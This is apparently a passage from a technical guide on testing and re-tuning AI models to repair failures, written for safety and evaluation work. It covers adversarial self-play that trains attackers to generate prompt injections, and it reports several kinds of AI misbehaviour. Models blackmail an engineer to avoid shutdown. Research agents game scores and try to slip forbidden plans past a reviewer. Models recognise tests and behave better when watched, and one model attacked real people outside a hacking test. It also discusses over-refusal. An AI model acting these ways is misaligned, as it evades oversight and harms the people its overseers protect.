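2. Choose a place where an outsider could plant text, such as the body of one email, and a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining private data.
3. Let the attacker draft an attack, try it on the defender, read the result and revise. It then submits a final version.
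4. Check that the attack is valid. If not, the attacker gets no reward.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue.
6. Reward the attacker for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing the original task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

Revising an attack based on earlier results works better than making independent attempts. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising broke more defenders' rules in the same number of tries, and its lead grew with more tries.

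The defender's reward in step 6 addresses the problem APL does not solve. A model that ignores every email would be safe from injections but would fail its task, so the defender gets no reward for refusing to do anything.

#### Checking that an attack is valid

An attacker under training will exploit any gap in the rules. If it could edit the user's instructions, it would win every time and the defender would learn nothing useful. So Wallace and colleagues let it change only one tool result or a few unprotected files. Programs and judge models reject attacks that break the rules, for example by being too long or in the wrong format.

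Jailbreaks need two further checks. The first rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and just ask for it in another form, such as a translation, because the attacker gains nothing new. The second rejects messages that no plausible user would write.

Some invalid successes are harder to catch. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules, where a reasonable answer counted as a violation. A shop running this kind of loop would probably see the same thing if its policy didn't define "30 days of purchase" for an order that arrived late. The attacker would keep using late orders, and the team should rewrite the policy before training on those cases.

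#### Keeping the attacks diverse

When trained against a single defender, early versions of the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, rewarded the attacker for probing each one's weaknesses. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each.

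Training the defender along with the attacker also helped. An attacker trained against fixed defenders became good at beating them, but did worse against unfamiliar ones and was more likely to repeat itself. In self-play, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, including old ones, so they had not simply traded old skills for new ones.

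A controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model provides the most direct evidence that this helps the defender. Wallace and colleagues trained the model against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could revise its attempts, and a self-play attacker. With self-play, the model improved fastest and ended up most resistant to direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. This agrees with APL's result on Mistral-7B.

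#### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI finished training the attacker, GPT-Red, before using it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Earlier attackers had supplied attacks for previous models, so each model release is one round of the loop at this level.

For indirect injections, which hide in material the model reads, Wallace and colleagues ranked the generated attacks by average success, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This split gives up some of the best training material, but it tests whether resistance extends to harder attacks than any in training. They also held back one dataset from each area and all of agentic coding, where a model uses many tools to work on software. GPT-5.6's resistance rose to between just over 50% and 89% across these held-out tests, so nearly half of the attacks in the hardest test may still have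 worked.

Results were better when GPT-Red attacked from scratch in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeding. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average attack success rates in OpenAI's indirect tests of 3.77% for Sol, the largest version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

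GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, after a person corrected one grading error. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers replayed old attacks without adapting them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red is a stronger attacker than people in these scenarios. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, and people did so in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

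The improvement did not extend to jailbreaks, which Sol resists about as well as GPT-5.5 does, according to the GPT-5.6 system card. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several messages, so this result would be expected if the loop mainly fixes the kinds of failure it searches for.

The post states that general abilities and over-refusal were unaffected, but it includes no figures. Given APL's results, an outside reader would most want to see those figures.

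#### The next round

OpenAI continued the method with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Astra also resisted jailbreaks better in a test where half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and handled harmful ones more safely. Much else changed between the two models, so these gains can't all be due to another round of attacks, but they show that robustness can improve without more over-refusal.

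An outside test by the security company Gray Swan found more failures. Using 1,810 attacks from its own competitions, Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed at 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. These rates are higher partly because they cover 15 attempts, whereas OpenAI's figures are averages per attempt. The attacks also came from a different source.

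### How much data to use in each round

APL generates 8,192 rewordings per round and trains the defender on the best 1,024. Training takes eight steps of 128 examples each, so the defender sees each example once before the attacker looks for new weaknesses. Small rounds keep the attacks current. Wang and colleagues did not compare different sizes, so 1,024 worked for them but is not known to be the best size.

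Thirty rounds are practical when nobody has to check anything. A full run of APL took about eight hours on a few GPUs. But Xu and colleagues advise labelling the new responses carefully in every round, which is the main burden for a team like the shop's. Such a team would do better with a few rounds of perhaps several hundred checked pairs each. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, two rounds gave nearly all the gain in safety.

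### When to refresh the reference model

In later rounds of DPO, the team can keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest version of the model. APL keeps the original, while Xu and colleagues replaced it after every round.

Replacing the reference each round allows the model to drift further. In the earlier refund example, training changed the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities by 22, so four such rounds can change it by 88 in total. Replacing the reference also resets every pair's margin to zero, so training pushes hard again on pairs the model has already learned.

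Keeping the original reference model for too long can hold back learning on difficult tasks. As a compromise, Xu and colleagues gradually moved the reference model's weights towards those of the current model during PPO training. Success on introductory programming problems rose from 42.3% to 44.4%, and on competition problems from 7.5% to 9.1%. They did not test this with DPO.

For a narrow repair like the refund complaints, keeping the original reference is the safer default. The team can replace it if training stops fixing new failures and the model's other skills have not declined. The team should still compare each new version with the original model, because small declines between rounds can add up to a large one.

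### Keeping old failures in the mix

During GPT-Red's self-play, the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. A defender trained only on the latest attacks could lose its resistance to earlier ones. None of these studies measures how many old examples are needed to prevent that. If the original reference model is kept, old examples interfere little with training on new failures, because DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model still handles well.

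The shop can put some of its old complaints into every round of training and save the rest for testing. OpenAI did the latter with Astra, testing it against jailbreaks found in earlier periods. It also stopped reporting results from the connector test and its stronger successor because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them. Tests this easy no longer measure progress, but they are still worth running because a sudden failure would show that a later round of training had undone an earlier repair.

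Ordinary tasks also belong in the training mix. Even GPT-Red's training included standard instruction-following and honesty exercises, so that learning to attack would not damage its other abilities.

### When to stop

A falling attack success rate can mean that the defender has improved or that the attacker has stopped finding new kinds of attack. To tell which, the team can run the current attacker against an older version of the model. If the attacker still breaks the old version easily, the new one has probably improved. If it fails against both, the team needs a better attacker, or at least a different one. Astra scores 99.99% on OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy tests, which cover direct injections, so those tests can hardly measure further progress, while Gray Swan's attacks still succeed.

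More rounds also bring diminishing returns. With APL, the harmlessness win rate peaked around round 25, compared with round 15 for plain DPO and for the fixed attacker. Stopping at the peak is reasonable, but if a team picks the best of 30 rounds by their scores on one small test, the top score will be partly due to luck. The team should confirm its choice on cases it has not used before.

The team should set its limits before the first round, including one for over-refusal. Suppose the shop will accept wrong refunds in at most 1% of new complaints, and wrongful refusals in at most 2% of cases where a refund is due. Across four successive versions, the rate of wrong refunds is 18%, 6%, 0.9% and 0.5%, and the rate of wrongful refusals is 1%, 1%, 2% and 6%. The shop should release the third version because it is the only one within both limits, even though the fourth makes fewer wrong refunds,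 the mistake the team set out to fix.

Small tests can't confirm limits this strict. If the assistant fails on 1% of complaints, the shop needs about 300 new complaints in each round for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

If every version that keeps wrong refunds within the limit also refuses too many customers, more rounds on the same kind of data are unlikely to help. The team may need more look-alikes, a clearer policy or a fix outside the model's weights.

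## When a failure counts as repaired

After a few rounds of testing and re-tuning, a team has to decide whether the failure it started with is gone. A failure counts as repaired when the new model meets three conditions:

- The failure class is rarer on held-out tests, meaning tests whose cases, and preferably format, played no part in the repair.
- Nothing else that matters has got worse.
- The tests still measure what they measured before the repair.

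The shop's first re-tuned assistant handled the complaints that the team had kept back correctly, but it wrongly refused the customer on day 12, so the failure was not yet repaired. The condition about the tests is easier to overlook. If the team wrote its training complaints and its new test complaints from the same template, the assistant may have learned to refuse whenever it sees that template, and a good score is weak evidence of how it treats real customers.

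A repair rarely brings the failure rate to zero. The shop decided to count this failure as repaired if at most 1% of new complaints result in a wrong refund.

### Is the drop bigger than chance?

Suppose the old assistant wrongly promises a refund in 10 of 200 held-out complaints and the new one in 4 of 200. To see whether luck could explain the drop from 5% to 2%, the team can divide it by its standard error:

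z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases, and p is the failure rate across both samples combined, 14/400 or 3.5%. The standard error is about 1.84 percentage points, so z is about 1.6, below the usual 5% threshold of 1.96. Two equally good assistants would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in ten.

This formula assumes that the two versions answered different, independent sets of complaints. Most teams run both versions on the same ones, and then only the complaints whose result changed carry any information. If b complaints went from fail to pass and c went from pass to fail, the formula becomes

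z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The totals of 10 and 4 fix the difference between b and c at six, but they leave the sum open:

| Newly passing (b) | Newly failing (c) | z | Exact probability of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.9 | 11% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 18% |

The last column assumes that, if training had made no difference, each changed complaint was as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass. It is more reliable than z when so few results have changed. The same totals can therefore be fairly good or rather weak evidence of a repair, and the team can't tell which unless it keeps the result of every case. The team should also read the newly failing complaints, because they may belong to a new failure class.

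A result short of the threshold doesn't show that the repair failed. If the true rates are 5% and 2%, a team with independent samples needs about 590 complaints per version for an 80% chance of passing the threshold. The team should choose the number in advance. If it adds complaints a few at a time and stops as soon as a result passes, it will too often conclude that a repair worked when it didn't.

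### From passing a test to being safer

A developer who re-tunes a model on its failures, and then sees it pass the test, usually concludes that the model is safer. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The old model failed because of a fault that would also appear in real use.
2. The new model really does fail less often, and neither luck nor a scoring error explains the improvement.
3. It fails less often because training removed the fault.
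4. Training did not add other faults that matter as much.

Statistics can support the claim that the new model fails less often, but they can't show why. The fault may be gone, or the model may have learned some surface feature of the test cases or learned to detect when it is being tested.

The inference is strongest when the test closely resembles the model's actual work. Real customers complain much as the test customers do, so even an assistant that has only learned to recognize such complaints will make fewer wrong promises. The inference is much weaker for failures that developers can't safely observe in real use. To test what a model does when it finds compromising material about an employee, a company has to invent the situation, and the model may learn to behave well only in invented situations.

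### Training on scenarios like the test

Anthropic faced this problem after its researchers found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train the behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4 using honeypots, which are scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

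The researchers tried the obvious repair first. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the test, and the researchers kept about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant did not take the bait. They then tried to improve the responses, and finally tried a quite different kind of data. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
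|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the right action | about 30 | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the right action and better reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

Every example in the first dataset showed the right action in a situation much like the test, yet misbehaviour fell by only a third. The same model wrote the better responses when given extra instructions. In those responses, the assistant explained why it would not take the opportunity to misbehave, whereas in the earlier ones it often just ignored the opportunity.

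The advice data is very different from the honeypots. In it, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. The assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Even so, training on this small dataset matched the best honeypot training and gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audit measures.

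So the honeypot-trained model passed its test without becoming better behaved in general, and training had not removed the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. It was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

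The advice data had almost no effect until its responses were good, so the result doesn't show that data works better the less it resembles the test. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no training.

These runs used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how well preference pairs built from the same scenarios would have worked. A pair with the blackmail as the rejected response might have taught the model more than an example that merely omits it. But Kutasov and colleagues say they have seen similar effects using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, which makes it less likely that the training method explains the result. They also compared many datasets by their honeypot scores, so the winning score is partly a product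 of selection, and the separate audit is stronger evidence.

They still think it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. They object to training on tests that stand for something broader. Blackmail in a fictional company matters mainly as a sign of what the model might do elsewhere, and training on that test can remove the blackmail without fixing the model's behavior in other situations. The refund failure is narrow, so the shop can train on complaints as long as it claims only to have repaired that failure, not to have made the assistant more honest in general.

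### Repairing ten failures against several tests each

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published three months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results from training against tests. They had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work in parallel to repair one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model (two to seven billion parameters) for about half an hour and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The ten failures included sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and hallucination.

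The agents knew the names of three to five benchmarks for each failure but never saw the test cases. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is about 60% but the geometric mean is only about 20%.

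#### How they held tests out

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never learned about. It had to test the same mechanism as the others, because one kind of failure can have several causes. A model that lies under pressure, for example, has a different problem from a model that lies because someone instructed it to, and a repair for one need not help with the other. The held-out cases also had to come from somewhere new:

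- For power seeking, the new element was the scenario. The agents worked against one set of text-adventure games, and the held-out test used other games from the same collection.
- For hallucination, it was the domain. The held-out test asked whether summaries agreed with their sources, using a different dataset.
- For prompt injection, it was the format as well. The model had to resist injections while using tools.

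The best-scoring method outperformed the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The gains remained when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

They picked those methods partly by their held-out scores, so the held-out benchmark was no longer an independent test. They therefore also tested the models with Petri, which had played no part in any choice. Petri is an auditing tool in which one model invents new scenarios and talks to the model under test for several turns, and a judge then rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The repaired models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

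The audits also show that a small gain on benchmarks may not make a model safer. For deception, where lower ratings are safer, the untrained model averaged 7.5. A method near the bottom of the ranking, with a benchmark score just above zero, raised the rating to 8.1. A method in the middle lowered it to 5.4, and the top method did no better, at 5.7. The comparison covered only two failures, with four methods each, but the pattern suggests that a team can stop trying to raise its benchmark score well before it runs out of ideas for doing so.

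#### One benchmark was not enough

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had a team of agents work on prompt injection using a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there and 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark. On a third, the figure was −11.9%, meaning the model was more vulnerable than before training.

A repeat of the experiment used jailbreaks and gave each of three teams a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark. On the jailbreak benchmarks a team had not worked against, its winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

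#### What the capability check missed

A method could win only if the trained model scored close to the untrained one on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed this check if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the untrained model's.

This rule is lenient. With 200 or 300 questions per test, the intervals are wide, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points would usually pass. They fairly describe the check as ruling out a collapse. But instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. That consistency is hard to attribute to chance, and few companies would release a model that had lost ten points in following instructions.

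The rule is lenient partly because it checks whether two intervals overlap instead of testing the difference directly. At an accuracy of 70% on 200 prompts, the intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points, while a direct test would detect a drop of about 9. Testing both models on the same prompts and counting the prompts whose results changed can usually detect even smaller drops.

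In a regression check, the team should also assume that the model has become unacceptably worse until test results show otherwise. The team first decides on the largest drop in accuracy it would accept, say three points, and passes the model only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies above −3. If accuracy falls by one point and the interval runs from −4 to +2, the model hasn't passed, and the team needs more test cases to tell whether the drop is acceptable.

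General tests would miss over-refusal, as adversarial preference learning's refusals on XSTest showed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked for it directly in a larger experiment, in which agents worked on ten kinds of harmful or unsafe behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The over-refusal check contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. On a combined safety score, the best method to pass every check reached 21.6, and the best rejected method reached 48.0. The rejected method's model did better on nine of the ten behaviours but refused more harmless requests. Without the over-refusal check, the search would have chosen that method.

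#### A nearly finished Claude

In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could write training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

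That is impressive for so little data. But the agent scored 65% on the same audit it had practised on. The audit also covers only ten failures, and a company's full alignment training has to cover many more.

#### Attempts to cheat

The researchers searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. No cheating attempt became a reported result, and only one ranked in the top three for its failure. That one was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. These figures exclude any cheating that the monitor missed.

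Human teams also rerun tests, often without thinking of it as cheating. Suppose the shop's assistant has a 2% chance of giving a wrong refund on each complaint. In a test of 200 complaints, it has about a 9% chance of giving at most one wrong refund, which is an error rate of 0.5% or lower. A team that runs the test ten times and reports the best result has a 61% chance of reporting a rate that low, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

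### Why the two studies came out differently

Training on honeypots left Claude's wider behaviour largely unchanged, but the automated researchers' repairs carried over to new tests. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The most likely explanation is the variety of tests. Anthropic's first datasets all imitated one family of honeypots. The automated researchers had to improve several benchmarks together, built by different people in different formats, and a trick that works on one rarely works on all. When the agents had only one benchmark, their repairs stopped generalising, as with Anthropic's first datasets.

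The two evaluations also required different amounts of generalisation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose held-out tests with the same mechanism as the original failure, while Anthropic's audit covered many kinds of misaligned behaviour. A repair that stops a model lying under pressure could meet the first standard but not the second.

The training method may have mattered as well. The agents could use any method that fitted in half an hour, and on sycophancy they closed 26.4% of the gap. When they were limited to supervised fine-tuning, with any data they could make, they closed at most 4.5%. When they could also penalise the model for moving away from a frozen copy's output probabilities, they closed 18.7%. These figures come from one run of each kind on one small model, and the researchers didn't check whether the differences carried over to held-out tests.

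Finally, the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and reported the best, while the fall from 22% to 15% was Anthropic's first attempt. Neither study varied all of these factors, so readers have to judge their relative importance. Some caution is warranted in any case, because seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

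### How a test loses its value

A test is useful because good scores on it usually go with good behaviour elsewhere. Training can break that connection in several ways, even when nobody intends it.

The crudest way to make a failure look repaired is to train on the test cases. This happens by accident when the pre-training data includes a published test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided the problem by using models whose pre-training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. A team using a newer model usually can't be sure that the model hasn't been trained on a published test, so it should write its own cases.

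Training on near copies, such as complaints from the same template, does similar damage. Even without a template, cases that one model writes from the same instructions will resemble each other in phrasing and plot.

A team can also wear a test out without training on it, by using its scores to choose among many versions.

Measures that a developer meant to hold out can leak into training by mistake. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of planned misbehavior. That works less well if training rewards reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a case in which a technical fault exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same fault had affected two earlier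 models before anyone noticed. Redwood Research estimates that someone who knew to look would probably have caught it by reading 100 random samples of what the reward system received.

### When models recognise tests

Redwood Research also warns that training on honeypots may make a model better at recognising tests, especially when the developer uses the same process to produce the training scenarios and the tests, and real use looks different. Training presents the model with many staged temptations and rewards good behaviour in all of them. The model could learn to behave well whenever it meets a temptation or whenever a situation looks staged, and both lessons fit the training data equally well.

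A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on its test score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of the test cases, the measured rate is 5.5%. If training then raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. This looks like a good repair, but the model misbehaves as often in real use as it did before.

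The strongest models now commonly recognize tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this without acting on it, so Anthropic's own measurement is more informative. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and counted the audit conversations in which recognition shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the share as 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without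 that information, a reader can't correct the audit results for the effect of recognition.

Other evidence suggests that recognising a test does improve behaviour, at least in some models. In the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they strengthened it. If that holds generally, models look safer than they are when they recognise a test.

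Reading what a model writes is an increasingly poor way to tell whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned it in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Lindsey adds that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In their experiments on larger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method that made a model show more signs of knowing about the test. Their judge could see only the model's text, so a method that made the model recognize tests more often without saying so would have passed.

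#### What to do about it

People on alignment forums disagree about how to fix this problem. Some would train on the situations that matter most, in far more varied forms, so that no common feature marks them as staged. Others answer that unusual situations look staged because they are unusual, and that testing generalisation requires them.

The alternative is to keep the most important scenarios out of training and teach the right behaviour with other data, as the advice dataset did for honeypots. This preserves the test, but the developer has to trust that good behaviour will carry over to the situations it fears most. The advice dataset shows that this can work, though one success on one family of scenarios is weak evidence for a general policy. Direct training is less risky for narrow faults like the refund promises, where real use is easy to observe.

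Developers also disagree with testers about particular results. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were trained better or because they recognized they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

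The incident also shows that models make the opposite mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the scene is simulated. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised, however, is only weak reassurance.

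### How to split the tests

A team should divide its cases before it writes any training data, and keep five sets apart:

| Set | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Known failures, their variants and harmless look-alikes | Every round |
| Development | Other cases from the same sources | Every round, to compare versions |
| Held-out | The same fault in new scenarios, subjects and formats | Once per release candidate |
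| Regression | Other tasks, harmless requests and failures repaired earlier | Every release candidate |
| Live | A random sample of recent real conversations | Before and after release |

The split between training and test sets should follow the source of each case. If the shop has complaints from 40 customers and ten rewordings of each, all ten versions of a complaint should go into the same set. Otherwise the test will contain rewordings of complaints the assistant has trained on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner count a set generated from templates by its underlying scenarios, so the shop has 40 cases for statistical purposes, not 400. It needs complaints from more customers before any of the calculations above will be worth much.

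The shop needs held-out cases that have the same cause as the original failure but different circumstances. The assistant promises refunds because it sympathizes with unhappy customers, so suitable cases might be an email with the order history attached, a complaint about a leaking bag, or a message from someone who received the shoes as a present. A case in which the customer lies about the purchase date would test for a different problem.

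Different people, or at least a different model with different instructions, should write the held-out cases. Holding back the strongest attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's injections, also makes the test harder than the training data. Real complaints with the names removed are better still, because they don't come from the process that wrote the training data.

The team should control who can read the held-out set. The automated researchers' held-out data was stored under a user account that only the scoring program could access. For a shop, a locked folder and a search of the training data for held-out sentences are enough. Someone should also read 100 random training examples before each run.

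Once the team has examined and repaired individual failures in the held-out set, those cases belong in the training or development set. New cases have to replace them, and teams tend to forget this ongoing work when they plan a repair.

### The release check

For the refund complaints, a check before release could go as follows.

1. Write down the limits, the number of cases and the judge's instructions before training starts, and leave them alone afterwards.
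2. Run the old and new versions on the same held-out complaints, using the final model. A team that trains the model further after the check has to check again, because later training can undo a repair. (The gains from Anthropic's constitution training did survive further reinforcement learning, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether theirs would.)
3. Have a person read every case whose result changed, and a sample of the others.
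4. Compare the failure rate with the limit. If the shop sees no wrong refunds in 300 independent complaints, or at most one in 475, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.
5. Do the same for customers who are owed a refund. With a limit of 2%, no wrongful refusals in 150 such cases is enough.
6. Run the regression set and pass the model only if the interval for each change excludes a drop larger than the team will accept.
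7. Compare the held-out result with the result on real conversations, replayed without any sign of a test. If the assistant does much better on the written cases, the team should suspect the cases before it trusts the score.
8. Release the new version to a small share of customers, and read a random sample of the refund conversations each week.

The limits in steps 4 and 5 are strict. An assistant that makes a wrong promise in 0.5% of complaints is well within the shop's limit, but it would handle 300 complaints without a mistake only 22% of the time. A small shop may reasonably accept a weaker guarantee, since a wrongly promised refund costs the price of a pair of shoes. A team whose assistant can move money or delete records has more reason to pay for a few thousand test cases.

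## Changing the prompt instead of the model

Some failures can be fixed by changing the prompt instead of training the model, but only to the extent that the model follows its prompt. Adding today's date to the system prompt stopped the shoe shop's assistant from miscounting days, while stricter wording of the refund rule fixed only some of the complaints.

### What counts as a prompt change

A prompt change can edit the examples in the prompt as well as the instructions. If the team deletes the edit, the old behaviour comes back. The effects of re-tuning stay in the model with any prompt, and the team can undo them only by going back to an earlier copy.

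A filter is a separate program or model that checks a message before the assistant reads it, or a reply before the customer sees it. It changes neither the prompt nor the weights. The shop could use one to block every reply that promises a refund on an order older than 30 days, but the assistant would still write the wrong promise, and the customer would still need a proper answer. In *SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish prompt-injection detectors, which can refuse to process a suspicious text, from the defences they compared, which must complete the user's task despite the injection.

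Soft prompts are harder to classify as a change to the prompt or to the model. A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. In soft prompting, a training algorithm searches for useful vectors and puts them in front of the user's text, while the model's weights stay frozen. These vectors need not correspond to any words. The survey *From Instruction to Output* (2026) notes that such methods give up interpretability in exchange for more consistent results. They also need access to the model's internal calculations, which rules out most models that a firm rents through an API. Nobody at the shop could read a soft prompt to check that it contains the right refund limit, so from here on, a prompt change means an edit in ordinary words.

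### What an edit can do, and what it can't guarantee

Today's date was a missing fact, but a prompt edit can also state a rule the developer never wrote down, such as that the shop doesn't exchange shoes worn outdoors. It can also clear up an ambiguity. "30 days of purchase" leaves open what happens when an order arrives late, so the edit can add "count from the day of delivery." When a rule is hard to put into words, examples may work better. Two or three sample replies can show how much sympathy to express before explaining the limit.

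In all of these cases the model has the ability and lacks only information. Telling a model to count carefully won't help much if it can't subtract dates, but giving it a calculator tool might.

An instruction also doesn't guarantee a particular reply. It shifts the probabilities of the possible replies, and a tendency from training can outweigh it, as happened with the unhappy customers. An attacker's text also reaches the model in the same stream as the developer's instructions, so the model must have learned which of the two to obey. Romanou and colleagues found that sensitivity to wording persists even in larger models and in those that reason before answering, and that rewording a test can change which model scores best.

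### How GEPA searches for a better prompt

Most people edit prompts by trial and error, and prompt optimisation automates that search. In *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto), a method from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), a language model reads a record of the failures and rewrites the prompt. The method needs a set of cases, a way to score the results and a limit on the number of runs, where a run is one attempt at one case.

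1. Split the cases into a feedback set, for finding faults, and a selection set, for comparing prompts. Score the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting one.
3. Run the system with this prompt on three feedback cases. Record the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the score and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message.
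4. Show this record to a model, which works out in words what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt. If the system uses several prompts, change one at a time.
5. Run the new version on the same three cases. If the score improves, add the new prompt to the pool and score it on the whole selection set. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 2 until the runs are used up, then keep the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

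The comments in step 3 are the main difference from reinforcement learning, which reduces each attempt to a number. A comment such as "The customer bought the shoes 40 days ago and the limit is 30" gives the reason a reply was wrong, while a score of zero shows only that it was wrong. A model can turn that reason into an instruction.

The choice of prompt in step 2 also matters. Suppose the shop has tested two prompts on ten complaints. Prompt A gets eight right, and prompt B gets six right, including the two that A gets wrong. A search that always edited the best prompt would abandon B. GEPA keeps both because A has the best or tied-best score on eight complaints and B does on six. It picks A for the next edit with probability 8/14 and B with 6/14. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always editing the best prompt raised it by 6.1.

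The resulting prompts give detailed, practical advice. In one task, a system answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. The starting instruction for the second search was a single line listing the inputs and the output. GEPA's version is about a page long and says to search for what the first search missed. For example, if the first result covers a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the second search should be for the region.

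### GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

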